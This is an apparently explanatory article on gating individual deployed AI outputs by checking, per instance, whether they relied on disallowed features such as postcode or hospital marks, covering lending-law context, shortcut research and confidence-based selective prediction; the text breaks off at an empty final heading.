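# Gating individual AI outputs on per-instance explanations during deployment

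## What it means to gate an AI output on its explanation

Gating is a way of supervising a deployed AI system one output at a time. An output is a prediction, score, answer or action that the model gives for a single input, such as approving one loan application or labeling one X-ray "abnormal". Before the output takes effect, a separate rule, the gate, estimates what the model based it on. If that includes something that should have played no part, such as an applicant's race or the mark that one hospital leaves on its X-rays, the gate holds the output back. The idea combines research on explaining individual predictions with research on classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low, which goes back at least to the 1970s. In an early combination, *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (2020), the reject rule withheld roughly 10 to 15% of decisions,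 and accuracy on the rest rose for every model. However, higher accuracy does not show that the rule catches decisions made for forbidden reasons, which a lender facing a discrimination claim has to worry about.

In July 2015 in Finland, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults on record, and the company had not looked at his income. It refused him because of a score from an outside provider, which awarded points for place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue according to how common bad credit records were in each group. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he would have met the company's criteria had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In April 2018, nearly three years after the refusal, Finland's National Non-Discrimination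 and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and attached a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. A gate would have had to catch the refusal before the applicant saw it.

### One denial, step by step

Suppose a lender uses a model that takes in four features, or properties, of a loan application: income, existing debt, payment history and postcode. The lender has decided that postcode must not influence the result, which makes it a disallowed feature. For one applicant, the model computes a repayment score of 0.56. This is below the cut-off of 0.60, so the model outputs a denial.

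A second program computes a signal of what that score relied on. Here the signal is a feature attribution, a number for each feature's contribution to this one score, and postcode gets −0.09. The gate compares the size of that number with the lender's threshold of 0.05. Since 0.09 is larger, the gate rejects the denial and falls back to a loan officer, a simpler model that doesn't take postcodes as input, or no answer at all. If the attribution had been −0.02, the gate would have released the denial. A lender that wants a milder measure can use a flag, which releases the output with a warning.

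The attribution is a per-instance explanation because it concerns one output; another applicant with the same postcode may get a different number. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) writes the general form as z = e(f, x), where an explainer e takes the model f and the input x and returns a relevance score for every feature of x. The lender could also use other signals, by changing the postcode and running the model again or by looking for traces of the postcode in the network's internal computations. But it may already have attributions, because companies use them to choose the reasons they must legally give customers, as *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman imposed a duty of this kind on Svea, ordering it to tell the applicant the logic of its automated decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's web notice *The Data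 Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

Whether postcode belongs on the list of disallowed features is a legal question, and the answer varies by jurisdiction and over time. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes a Finnish case of direct multiple discrimination in which place of residence was one of the grounds. In the United States, a postcode rule usually causes trouble because postcode is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a disallowed one such as race. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declared that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not prohibit neutral-looking criteria merely because they disadvantage one group more. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, notes that numerous state laws still do. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration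 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that in October two organisations sued over the change. A gate's list is separate from the model, so a lender can amend the list without retraining the model.

### Measuring a gate

In a hypothetical case, the lender knows that 100 of 1,000 denials rest on postcode and the other 900 do not. The signal sorts them as follows.

| Size of the postcode attribution | Denials resting on postcode | Acceptable denials |
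|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 60 | 45 |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.10 | 30 | 135 |
| Under 0.05 | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.05, the gate rejects 90 of the 100 bad denials, a detection rate of 90%. It also rejects 180 of the 900 acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Coverage, the share of outputs that the gate releases, is 73%. Raising the threshold to 0.10 cuts the false-alarm rate to 5% and lifts coverage to 89.5%, but detection drops to 60%. The gate now releases the denial of the applicant with the 0.09 attribution.

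AUROC measures how well the signal separates bad denials from acceptable ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad denial has a higher signal than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and the table gives about 0.89. AUROC is useful for comparing signals but doesn't help in choosing a threshold. It also doesn't depend on how rare the fault is, even though rarity strongly affects what share of rejections are justified.

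No real lender has the truth column. Researchers usually create one by planting a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) did this with handwritten digits and chest X-rays, for classifiers that combine images and text. At one threshold, the check caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% on the digits and 6.7% on the X-rays. AUROC was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. In one X-ray case, deleting the planted token switched the output from abnormal to normal, which showed that the classifier had relied on it. However, the test pools had at most 15 inputs per group for digits and 10 for X-rays, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of how the check would perform in a hospital's daily use.

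### Audits, stream monitors and content filters

An audit examines a model, usually before deployment, and ends in a verdict on the model. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) gives a strict criterion that an auditor could apply, under which a classifier is legitimate only if changing the discriminatory features never changes its decision on any input. The model fails if its decision changes for even one applicant. A gate is meant only to identify which of next month's denials are affected, which the failed audit does not show.

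In practice, auditors work with samples. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by collecting training examples that contain a suspicious cue but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label for these examples significantly more often than for a control group without the cue, *UNMASK* tests the cue further. This screening requires many correctly labeled examples, but at run time the lender has one applicant and no label.

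A stream monitor is easier to mistake for a gate because it runs during deployment. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tracks a bank's loan decisions as they come in and estimates quantities such as demographic parity, the difference between two groups' chances of getting a loan. After each decision, the monitor takes less than a millisecond to update an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. The interval narrows with more decisions. The monitor can only warn. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same type, which warns when the gap between groups passes a set limit. A test on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025 found that machines made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, while the share for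 German often fell below 80%.

Such a monitor cannot single out a faulty decision. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use a simple model in which each decision is a coin toss and fairness is the running average of the outcomes. The toss at step t can move that average by at most 1/t, so the ten-thousandth decision shifts it by no more than 0.0001, however badly the model reached it. The monitor can also miss a model that relies on postcode in every decision, because a model that marks some postcodes down and others up may still approve both groups at the same rate.

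Cano and colleagues also describe enforcers, which overwrite outcomes rather than just warn about them. Enforcers act on single cases, but for reasons unrelated to the case. The simplest enforcer for outcomes returns a 1 whenever the running average is at or below the target and a 0 otherwise, so a bank could give one applicant a loan because the previous applicant was refused.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) also assesses accuracy over a population. It tests whether a classifier will do about as well on a new user's unlabelled data as it did on its test set. For each input, the filter uses signals such as the model's confidence to estimate the probability that the model is right. It then averages these estimates over each dataset and tests whether the user's average stays within a chosen margin of the test average. The result, SUITABLE or INCONCLUSIVE, applies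 to the whole dataset. Across nearly 29,000 experiments on land-use images, the filter never passed a dataset on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points.

That result is strong for its purpose, but Pouget and colleagues say they do not accept or reject individual inputs, and they list the focus on average performance as a limitation. Accuracy is also the wrong quantity here, because a credit model that relies on postcode can be accurate and would then pass the filter.

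A content filter, like a gate, judges each output as it appears, but it looks at what the output contains. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish the concepts a model expresses from the concepts it relies on. They point out that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the screening model's score depends on it. A content filter would pass the word "declined" in either case. A model may also be designed to rely on a concept without expressing it. For example, a chatbot that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, but its reply should contain none.

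### Why not repair the model

If a lender knows that postcode distorts its denials, the obvious remedy is to fix the model, and sometimes this works very well. Fel and colleagues penalise a model during training for depending on a chosen concept. They tested this on bird photographs whose backgrounds perfectly predicted the type of bird, so a model could fit the training labels from the background alone. The repaired classifier reached ceiling accuracy even on the worst-performing group of images. Anyone who owns the model and knows the faulty feature in advance should probably try this before building a gate.

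Svea did not own the model behind its score. A company that buys predictions from a vendor cannot retrain the model, so a gate may be the only control it has. It also cannot read the network's internal activations, which limits the signals the gate can use. It may have to depend on the vendor's own explanations, and *The Bouncer Problem* lists reasons a provider might hide a feature, including protecting business secrets and avoiding bad press.

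The other standard remedy is to delete the feature. A postcode column is easy to drop from a table, though other columns may still act as proxies. Features are harder to delete from images and text. A hospital's mark may appear anywhere in an image, and a résumé can reveal gender through a first name or a gap for maternity leave.

The fault may also be intermittent. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies how trained vision models' reliance on a shortcut varies from image to image. When the fault affects only a few outputs, retraining to fix them alters the model's behaviour on all outputs, whereas a gate does not change the outputs it releases.

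### The argument in four premises

The case for gating rests on four claims:

1. There is a fact about what this particular output relied on.
2. A signal available at run time tracks that fact.
3. Some threshold on the signal catches enough bad outputs at a bearable false-alarm rate.
4. What happens after a rejection is better than the output rejected.

All four premises have to hold. As a rough first definition for premise 1, an output relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change the output. The other premises are easier to judge against a working system, such as the one Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) built in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. Their gate, IFAC, checks the predictions of an ordinary classifier, for instance one that predicts whether a person has a high or low income. It first checks whether the person belongs to a subgroup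 for which the classifier's predictions look discriminatory. If so, it finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar outside it, and compares the proportion in each set with the favourable outcome. If the proportions differ by more than 0.3, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. It then withholds the prediction and gives a human reviewer the reason, or reverses the prediction if the classifier was also unsure.

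This is weak evidence for premise 2. The neighbours' outcomes come from the training data, so the comparison shows a pattern in recorded incomes, not what the classifier used for this person. IFAC could therefore reject a prediction that did not use race and release one that did.

The results bear on premise 3 only indirectly, because they are figures for groups. With coverage set at 80%, a gate that rejected on low confidence alone left a gap of 0.4 between white men and black women in how often the classifier missed a high income. Under IFAC, the largest gap between any two groups was 0.2, but accuracy was lower, at 0.80 against 0.83. Lenders and colleagues report no detection rate for individual predictions that relied on race or sex, and the data don't record which ones did.

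The IFAC study offers two examples for premise 4. In both, IFAC rejected a "low income" prediction for a black woman in management. Many of the white men in the first woman's comparison group had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might reasonably let the prediction stand. The second woman matched her comparison group on education and hours, so a reviewer would have good grounds to overrule the model. The study had no reviewers, so it is unknown whether real ones would tell the two cases apart.

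A lender's choice of fallback can be enough to make premise 4 fail. If the gate withholds a denial and nobody takes up the application, an applicant like the man buying building materials still has no loan, just as if he had been refused.

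## When one output relies on a disallowed feature

Premise 1 requires there to be a fact about what a particular output relied on. Roughly, an output relies on a feature if changing only that feature would change the output. This definition is nearly good enough for a postcode in a table of loan data, because anyone with access to the model can enter another postcode and compare the results. It is harder to apply when two features carry the same information, or when nobody can say what changing only that feature would mean.

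### Changed scores and changed decisions

Let x = (d, r) be an application, where d is the value of the disallowed feature and r is everything else, and let f(x) be the model's score for it. Changing only the disallowed feature gives x′ = (d′, r). The score relies on the feature if f(x) and f(x′) differ, and the decision relies on it if the two scores fall on different sides of the approval threshold.

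Suppose the threshold is 0.50. One applicant scores 0.46 and another scores 0.20, and neutralising the postcode would raise each score by 0.07, to 0.53 and 0.27. Only the first applicant is denied a loan because of the postcode. A penalty of this size changes the decision only for applicants who score from 0.43 to just under 0.50. If the scores of denied applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, 14% of those applicants would fall in that range.

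A gate that checks for changed decisions would release the denial at 0.20, so a loan officer wouldn't have to review an application that would be denied either way. A gate that checks for changed scores would reject both denials, which is safer if the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, since the same 0.07 difference could then make an approved loan more expensive. The test also applies to approvals, although applicants are unlikely to complain about those. An approval at 0.53 that would have been a denial at 0.46 relies on the postcode just as much.

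Research on image classifiers often uses the score to test for reliance. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) counts a classifier as relying on a visual cue if removing the cue lowers the predicted class's score by more than a minimum amount, even if the predicted label stays the same. A gate also needs a minimum, because almost any edit to an input changes a neural network's score a little.

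The figure of 0.53 depends on what the lender substitutes for the real postcode. Suppose the lender serves three equally common postcodes, and the applicant at 0.46 lives in A. The same application would score 0.48 from B and 0.53 from C. The denial relies on postcode when compared with C, but not when compared with B or with the average of all three, which is 0.49. All three comparisons are defensible, so the lender should choose one before the gate goes live to avoid picking whichever gives the result it wants.

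### When two features each suffice

Now suppose the model subtracts 0.07 if the applicant's postcode or bank branch points to a certain neighbourhood, but only once if both do.

| Postcode | Bank branch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.46 |
| Changed | Real | 0.46 |
| Real | Changed | 0.46 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.53 |

Changing either feature alone leaves the decision the same, so by the definition the denial relies on neither, even though the applicant lost the loan because of the neighbourhood. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual example is a victim hit by two bullets, each fatal on its own.

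The obvious remedy is to change both features together, but someone has to know which features to pair. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 features have 1,048,575 of them. The same problem arises with images. The UrbanCars dataset, which Wang and Lu used, contains two shortcuts, the scene behind the car and an object that appears with it. If either shortcut is enough to produce the classifier's answer, removing only the background won't reveal that the classifier uses it.

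Training data can encourage a model to rely on a disallowed feature. Fel and colleagues used bird photographs whose labels did not penalize a model for learning the background instead of the bird, or for learning both.

The other sufficient feature may instead be a permitted one, such as several missed payments. Changing the postcode would again leave the denial in place, but here that is arguably the right result, because the missed payments justify the denial by themselves. The scores look the same in both cases, so only the lender's list of disallowed features distinguishes them.

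### The same applicant of another race

A model with no race column passes the counterfactual test for race on every application, because there is nothing to change. It can still penalise postcode A, and if most people in A are Black and most people in C are white, the penalty falls mainly on Black applicants. The lender can disallow the postcode too, which gives the test a feature to change. However, a proxy may also carry information the lender is entitled to use. Perhaps 0.03 of the 0.07 reflects a factory closure that has made local incomes less secure, while the other 0.04 has no such explanation, and neutralising the postcode removes both parts.

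Alternatively, the lender can keep race as the disallowed feature and ask how the same applicant would have scored had she been white. Suppose her file records her race, but the model never receives it. Changing the record leaves her score at 0.46. Also changing her postcode to one where mostly white people live raises it to 0.53. Then giving her the average income of white applicants with her education might raise it to 0.58. The first change isolates direct use of race, the second adds the effect of segregated housing, and the third adds the effect of unequal pay.

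No experiment on the model can settle which comparison is right, because the disagreement is about what race is and which of its consequences a lender should be held responsible for. A gate based on the record alone would reject nothing here, while one based on the full set of changes would reject many denials that rest on income, which lenders are normally allowed to consider. So premise 1 holds for a feature that someone can change by itself, but it holds for race only after someone has decided what else changes with it.

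Some image datasets avoid the problem by design. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so Wang and Lu could keep the bird and replace only the background. They excluded pairs in which the removal had failed, altered other content or left obvious traces of editing. Other image features can be harder to separate. Recolouring the bird, for example, may also change the evidence about its species. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares methods of training image classifiers to use the intended evidence, and its results suggest that reliance on a shortcut is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be isolated from the object. That finding is about training, but a gate that compares x with x′ needs the same separation.

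### Encoded but unused, and removed but still active

A network might reduce each X-ray to two internal numbers, a and b, where a measures how cloudy the lungs look and b is 1 if the image came from a particular hospital and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 × a + 0 × b. For an image with a = 0.8 and b = 1, the output is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if b changes to 0. So b reveals whether the image came from that hospital, but the output does not rely on b. A gate that rejected every output whose activations reveal the hospital would reject all of that hospital's X-rays, even though none of the outputs rely on b. Gates that use probes are at risk of this error because a probe can detect b without detecting that its weight is zero.

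Wang and Lu studied a nearly opposite case, in which a cue goes on affecting the output after they have overwritten it part-way through the network. They ran the same classifier on an image and on a matched copy without the cue. Then, at one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's location in the original run, replaced them with those from the cue-free run, and let the network finish. The share of the cue's effect that this undid is

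W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

Suppose a water background raises the score for "waterbird" from 2.0 to 4.0. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 2.2, W is 0.9. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 3.8, W is 0.1.

Wang and Lu tried this with two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In 86 to 93% of image-cue pairs, W dropped to a low level and stayed there. The drop typically came 57 to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and classifier. In most pairs, the cue's trace in the activations had begun to spread beyond its original location before W fell, which suggests that later layers no longer depended on that location.

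In the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" refers to overwriting the cue's location in a late layer, not to removing the cue from the image. Removing it from the image does take away its effect, because Wang and Lu define the effect by that removal, so the result doesn't undermine the comparison of f(x) with f(x′). But a gate that tests reliance by overwriting the late layer would detect little change and release the output. Those releases would be mistakes, because Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the cue had a substantial effect.

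Depth also matters for correction. The best replacement before the drop in W gave 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points more accuracy on the worst-performing group of images than the best one after it. But the shortcuts in these benchmarks and their locations were already known, whereas a gate for hospital X-rays would first have to find the mark.

### Reliance on average and in one output

A model can rely on a feature in general without every output doing so. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition of the general kind. They divide the input z into a core part c and a spurious part s. In the training data, s carries information about the correct answer y that c lacks. In deployment it carries none. Let h(z) be the model's output and h̄(c) its average output over all deployment cases with the same core part. The expected squared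 error in deployment, with E standing for the average over cases, is then

E[(h(z) − y)²] = E[(h̄(c) − y)²] + E[(h(z) − h̄(c))²].

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the output stopped varying with s. The second term is the error this variation adds. If it is above zero, the model relies on the spurious part.

This is an average, so very different models can have the same value. Suppose that in one model a hospital mark shifts 10 of every 1,000 outputs by 0.20 from their average and has no effect on the rest. The second term is 0.01 × 0.20² = 0.0004. In another model the mark shifts all 1,000 outputs by 0.02, and the term is again 0.0004. A gate should block ten outputs per 1,000 from the first model, but either all or none from the second, depending on whether a shift of 0.02 is acceptable.

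Dropping the average gives a measure for a single output, the distance between h(z) and h̄(c), but this measure can mislead. In the example with three postcodes, the same application from B would score 0.48, only 0.01 below the average of 0.49. Yet changing its postcode to C would still turn the denial into an approval.

Tanaka and colleagues also ran an experiment in which "holding the rest fixed" has an exact meaning. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem, using features computed from sampled values of the function to be minimised. Both algorithms use only the order of those values, so stretching the values without reordering them cannot change which algorithm does better. On 240 test problems, stretching the values changed 23 of the 59 features but none of the results. The model's R², a measure of how well its predictions fit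 the results, still fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model using only the other 36 features scored 0.45 with and without stretching.

The drop is strong evidence that the full model relied on information that could not matter, even though it also had the 36 sound features. It is uncertain whether the restricted model would also do better on other types of function, because the comparison became inconclusive when Tanaka and colleagues allowed for variation in the 24 functions behind their test problems. Like an audit, the test does not show which predictions went wrong.

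Good average accuracy can also hide reliance. Wang and Lu tested GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the worst results. On Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, it raised that group's accuracy from 75.8% to 91.0%. But the distance between the model's predictions and cue-free ones, measured on a scale where 0 means the cue has no remaining influence, fell only from 0.89 to 0.64. Presumably the background still shifted many scores, but not enough to change the predicted class.

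### Who disallows a feature

Someone also has to decide which features to disallow. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately hurt one group, even unintentionally. The lender could defend itself by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means.

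The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in effect since 21 July, removed the effects test. Disparate treatment, meaning different treatment on a prohibited basis, is still illegal. A credit-scoring system may not use race, sex or any other prohibited basis as a variable, except age, which a statistically sound system may use as long as it does not count against elderly applicants.

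The official commentary now permits neutral criteria unless they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Suppose one lender adds a penalty for postcode A to keep Black applicants out, while another lender's model learns the same penalty from repayment records. On the CFPB's reading, only the first lender violates the federal act, because only it had a discriminatory purpose. The two models may be identical, in which case the counterfactual test would return 0.46 and 0.53 for both. A gate can establish that a denial relied on postcode, but not why the postcode was in the model.

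The rule still makes the basis of a decision more important relative to its effects. On the CFPB's reading, a gap in approval rates no longer supports a federal credit claim by itself, so the dispute is now about what the lender used and why. *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026), in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, describes a shift in risk from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document decisions. The CFPB had changed its own practice before the rule took effect. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, reports that the agency told Congress in the spring that it had dropped disparate impact from supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A gate's records could help a lender show that race was not an input, but they could also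 show an investigator that one suspicious proxy was decisive in thousands of denials.

Lenders still cannot ignore disparate effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the rule to matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business credit. Even there, state laws may apply. Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down that state's rule.

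Borrowers can also still argue in court that the federal credit act includes an effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided the point. By the CFPB's own account, one federal appeals court accepted such claims in 1982 and two others have assumed they are available. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will adopt the CFPB's reading. The National Urban League and an association of community developers brought the October lawsuit in Massachusetts that Rouzer describes. It is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

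Supporters of the rule first cite the wording of the credit act, which lacks the phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect", found in other civil rights statutes. They also argue that liability for effects pushes lenders to consider race when designing policies, in order to balance the results, and discourages new products that might extend credit to more people.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the change, and National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025) urged the agency to keep the existing regulation. Critics point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs in the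 October case, cites fifty years of consistent authority. Critics also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB replies that intentional proxies remain illegal and that Congress chose not to impose wider liability.

The dispute over wording is for the courts to settle. The critics have a good point about AI models, because a ban on intentional proxies does not cover a model that learns to penalise a postcode without anybody intending it. The supporters' concern applies to gates too, since a lender that set its gate's threshold by checking how many Black applicants each setting would approve would be making a race-conscious choice.

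In medicine, the usual reason to disallow a feature is that it has no medical relevance. A hospital's mark on an X-ray, for example, shows nothing about the lungs, and it can stop predicting the label in deployment. In lending, race could keep predicting repayment and still be illegal to use. A clinical gate that works should therefore improve accuracy when the model moves to a new hospital, whereas a credit gate that works may lower accuracy.

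Whether a feature is medically relevant can be unclear, and may depend on the model's task. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a "portable" label on the image is evidence about the patient's health. But it is not a sign of pneumonia, and a doctor who wants a second reading of the lungs would want the model to ignore it. If the model is instead deciding which patients a doctor should see first, the label may be a good reason to move a patient up the list.

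## Rejecting outputs the model is unsure of

The best-established kind of gate is selective prediction, which releases a prediction when the model's confidence (the probability it gives to the class it chose) is high enough and otherwise rejects it. This requires no explanation and almost no extra computation, because a classifier already computes its confidence. A gate that uses explanations therefore has to catch errors that a confidence threshold would miss. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies this kind of test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a prediction, by comparing them with the model's confidence as a way of spotting errors.

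### Chow's rule

The standard rule for setting the threshold comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 work. Suppose a wrong output has a loss of 1, a correct one a loss of 0 and a rejection a loss of d. If the top class has probability p, releasing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and releasing any other class has an expected loss at least as high. The gate should therefore release the output only if 1 − p is at most d, which means p must be at least 1 − d.

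With d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. A hospital might choose this value if a second reading by a radiologist cost a tenth as much as a wrong result. The gate would release a finding with confidence 0.93, because the expected cost of releasing it is 0.07, and reject one with confidence 0.85, because that cost is 0.15. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the confidence falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a gate with d = 0.2 treats 0.88 and 0.96 alike. The cost of rejection can also vary by case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If delay is dangerous for emergency patients, the hospital could set d to 0.3 for them and release findings with confidence of 0.7 or higher.

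A lender's two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule: find the output with the lowest expected cost, and reject it if rejection would cost less. Suppose refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and lending to someone who defaults costs 1.5. The expected costs are equal at a repayment probability of 0.60, so that is the lender's cut-off. For the applicant who scored 0.56, a denial has an expected cost of 0.56 and an approval 0.66. If a loan officer's review costs only 0.1, the gate should reject the denial and send the case to the officer. At that review cost, it should release denials only at scores of 0.10 or below and approvals only at about 0.93 or above.

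So the gate would have sent that applicant to a loan officer because her repayment was uncertain, not because of her postcode. If the postcode penalty had lowered her score to 0.08, the gate would have released the denial.

Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, also withhold a middle band of scores. They choose its edges so that the model ranks the remaining applicants as accurately as possible, because a credit model's quality often depends on how well it ranks applicants.

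### The risk-coverage curve

Selective risk is the error rate among the outputs a gate releases. It equals the share of all outputs that are both released and wrong, divided by coverage. Here are ten hypothetical predictions in order of confidence.

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Selective risk if the gate releases down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Correct | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | Correct | 0% |
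| 3 | 0.97 | Correct | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | Correct | 0% |
| 5 | 0.93 | Correct | 0% |
| 6 | 0.91 | Correct | 0% |
| 7 | 0.86 | Wrong | 14% |
| 8 | 0.80 | Correct | 13% |
| 9 | 0.67 | Wrong | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 30% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the last column against coverage. At full coverage the risk is 30%. As the gate gets stricter, the risk drops to 22% and then 13%, rises to 14% at 70% coverage because the gate has just rejected a correct prediction, and reaches zero at 60% coverage. A threshold of 0.9 gives this 60% coverage. With d = 0.1, the four rejections add up to a loss of 0.4, whereas releasing everything would give a loss of 3.

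Many organisations can't put a price on a rejection. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both of these approaches, and pricing rejections, lead to the same kind of gate, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a cutoff.

The quality of the ranking therefore limits what the gate can do. A perfect ranking would put the seven correct predictions first and have zero risk at 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that calibration does little to close the gap between real gates and this ideal. Calibration adjusts confidence so that predictions at 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Most such adjustments preserve the order of the cases, so the gate releases the same ones at a given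 coverage. In tests on images from 100 classes, temperature scaling, a common adjustment, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five independently trained networks reduced the gap most. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, because a threshold of 0.9 only makes sense if the probabilities are accurate.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

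Ten cases give little evidence about the next thousand. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes an algorithm that sets the threshold using a larger set of labelled cases. It ranks them by confidence, tries a series of thresholds, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate among released cases for each threshold.

Suppose a designer fixes a threshold in advance, and the model is correct on all 1,000 labelled cases above it. If the true error rate were b, this would happen with probability (1 − b)^1000. That probability falls to 0.001 when b is about 0.7%, so the designer can be 99.9% confident that the true error rate is below 0.7%. Because the algorithm tries several thresholds, it applies a stricter standard to each.

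Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a network that misclassified about 6.5% of small photographs from ten classes. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence. On separate test images, the gate released 79% of predictions, and 0.92% of those were wrong. Later methods deal with complications such as a stricter threshold giving a higher risk, as happened in the table. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a bound for this situation from how stable the chosen threshold is when the data change slightly.

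Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If a hospital's mark on the labelled X-rays predicts illness, a model that relies on the mark can meet the guarantee, but the guarantee no longer holds when the model moves to another hospital. Rabanser and Papernot tested gates on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. The gates fell further short of the ideal on those images, and rejecting low-confidence cases no longer left only the easy ones.

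Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across released cases. An overall rate of 1% is compatible with a rate of 30% in a group that makes up 2% of those cases.

### Confident for a bad reason

A finding with a confidence of 0.98 passes a threshold of 0.9 regardless of what produced it. Suppose the second prediction in the table had been wrong because the model relied on a hospital's mark. The risk at 60% coverage would then be 17% instead of zero. A stricter threshold would raise the risk to 20% at 50% coverage, and to 50% if the gate released only two cases.

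Ordinary training can produce such errors. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that a standard classifier can use a shortcut to classify most of its training examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then contribute little to further training, which therefore does less to teach the classifier the proper features.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with two features, a and s. The true label is positive whenever a is above zero, and s usually has the same sign as a. A classifier trained mainly on cases where the signs match might learn to predict "positive" whenever a + s is above zero. If a = −1 and s = 3, the true label is negative, but the classifier confidently predicts "positive" because the sum, 2, is well above zero. The paper studies how to choose examples for people to label,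 and it found that looking for uncertain cases misses errors like this one. A confidence gate also misses them, because the classifier is confident in its wrong prediction.

### How abstaining affects different groups

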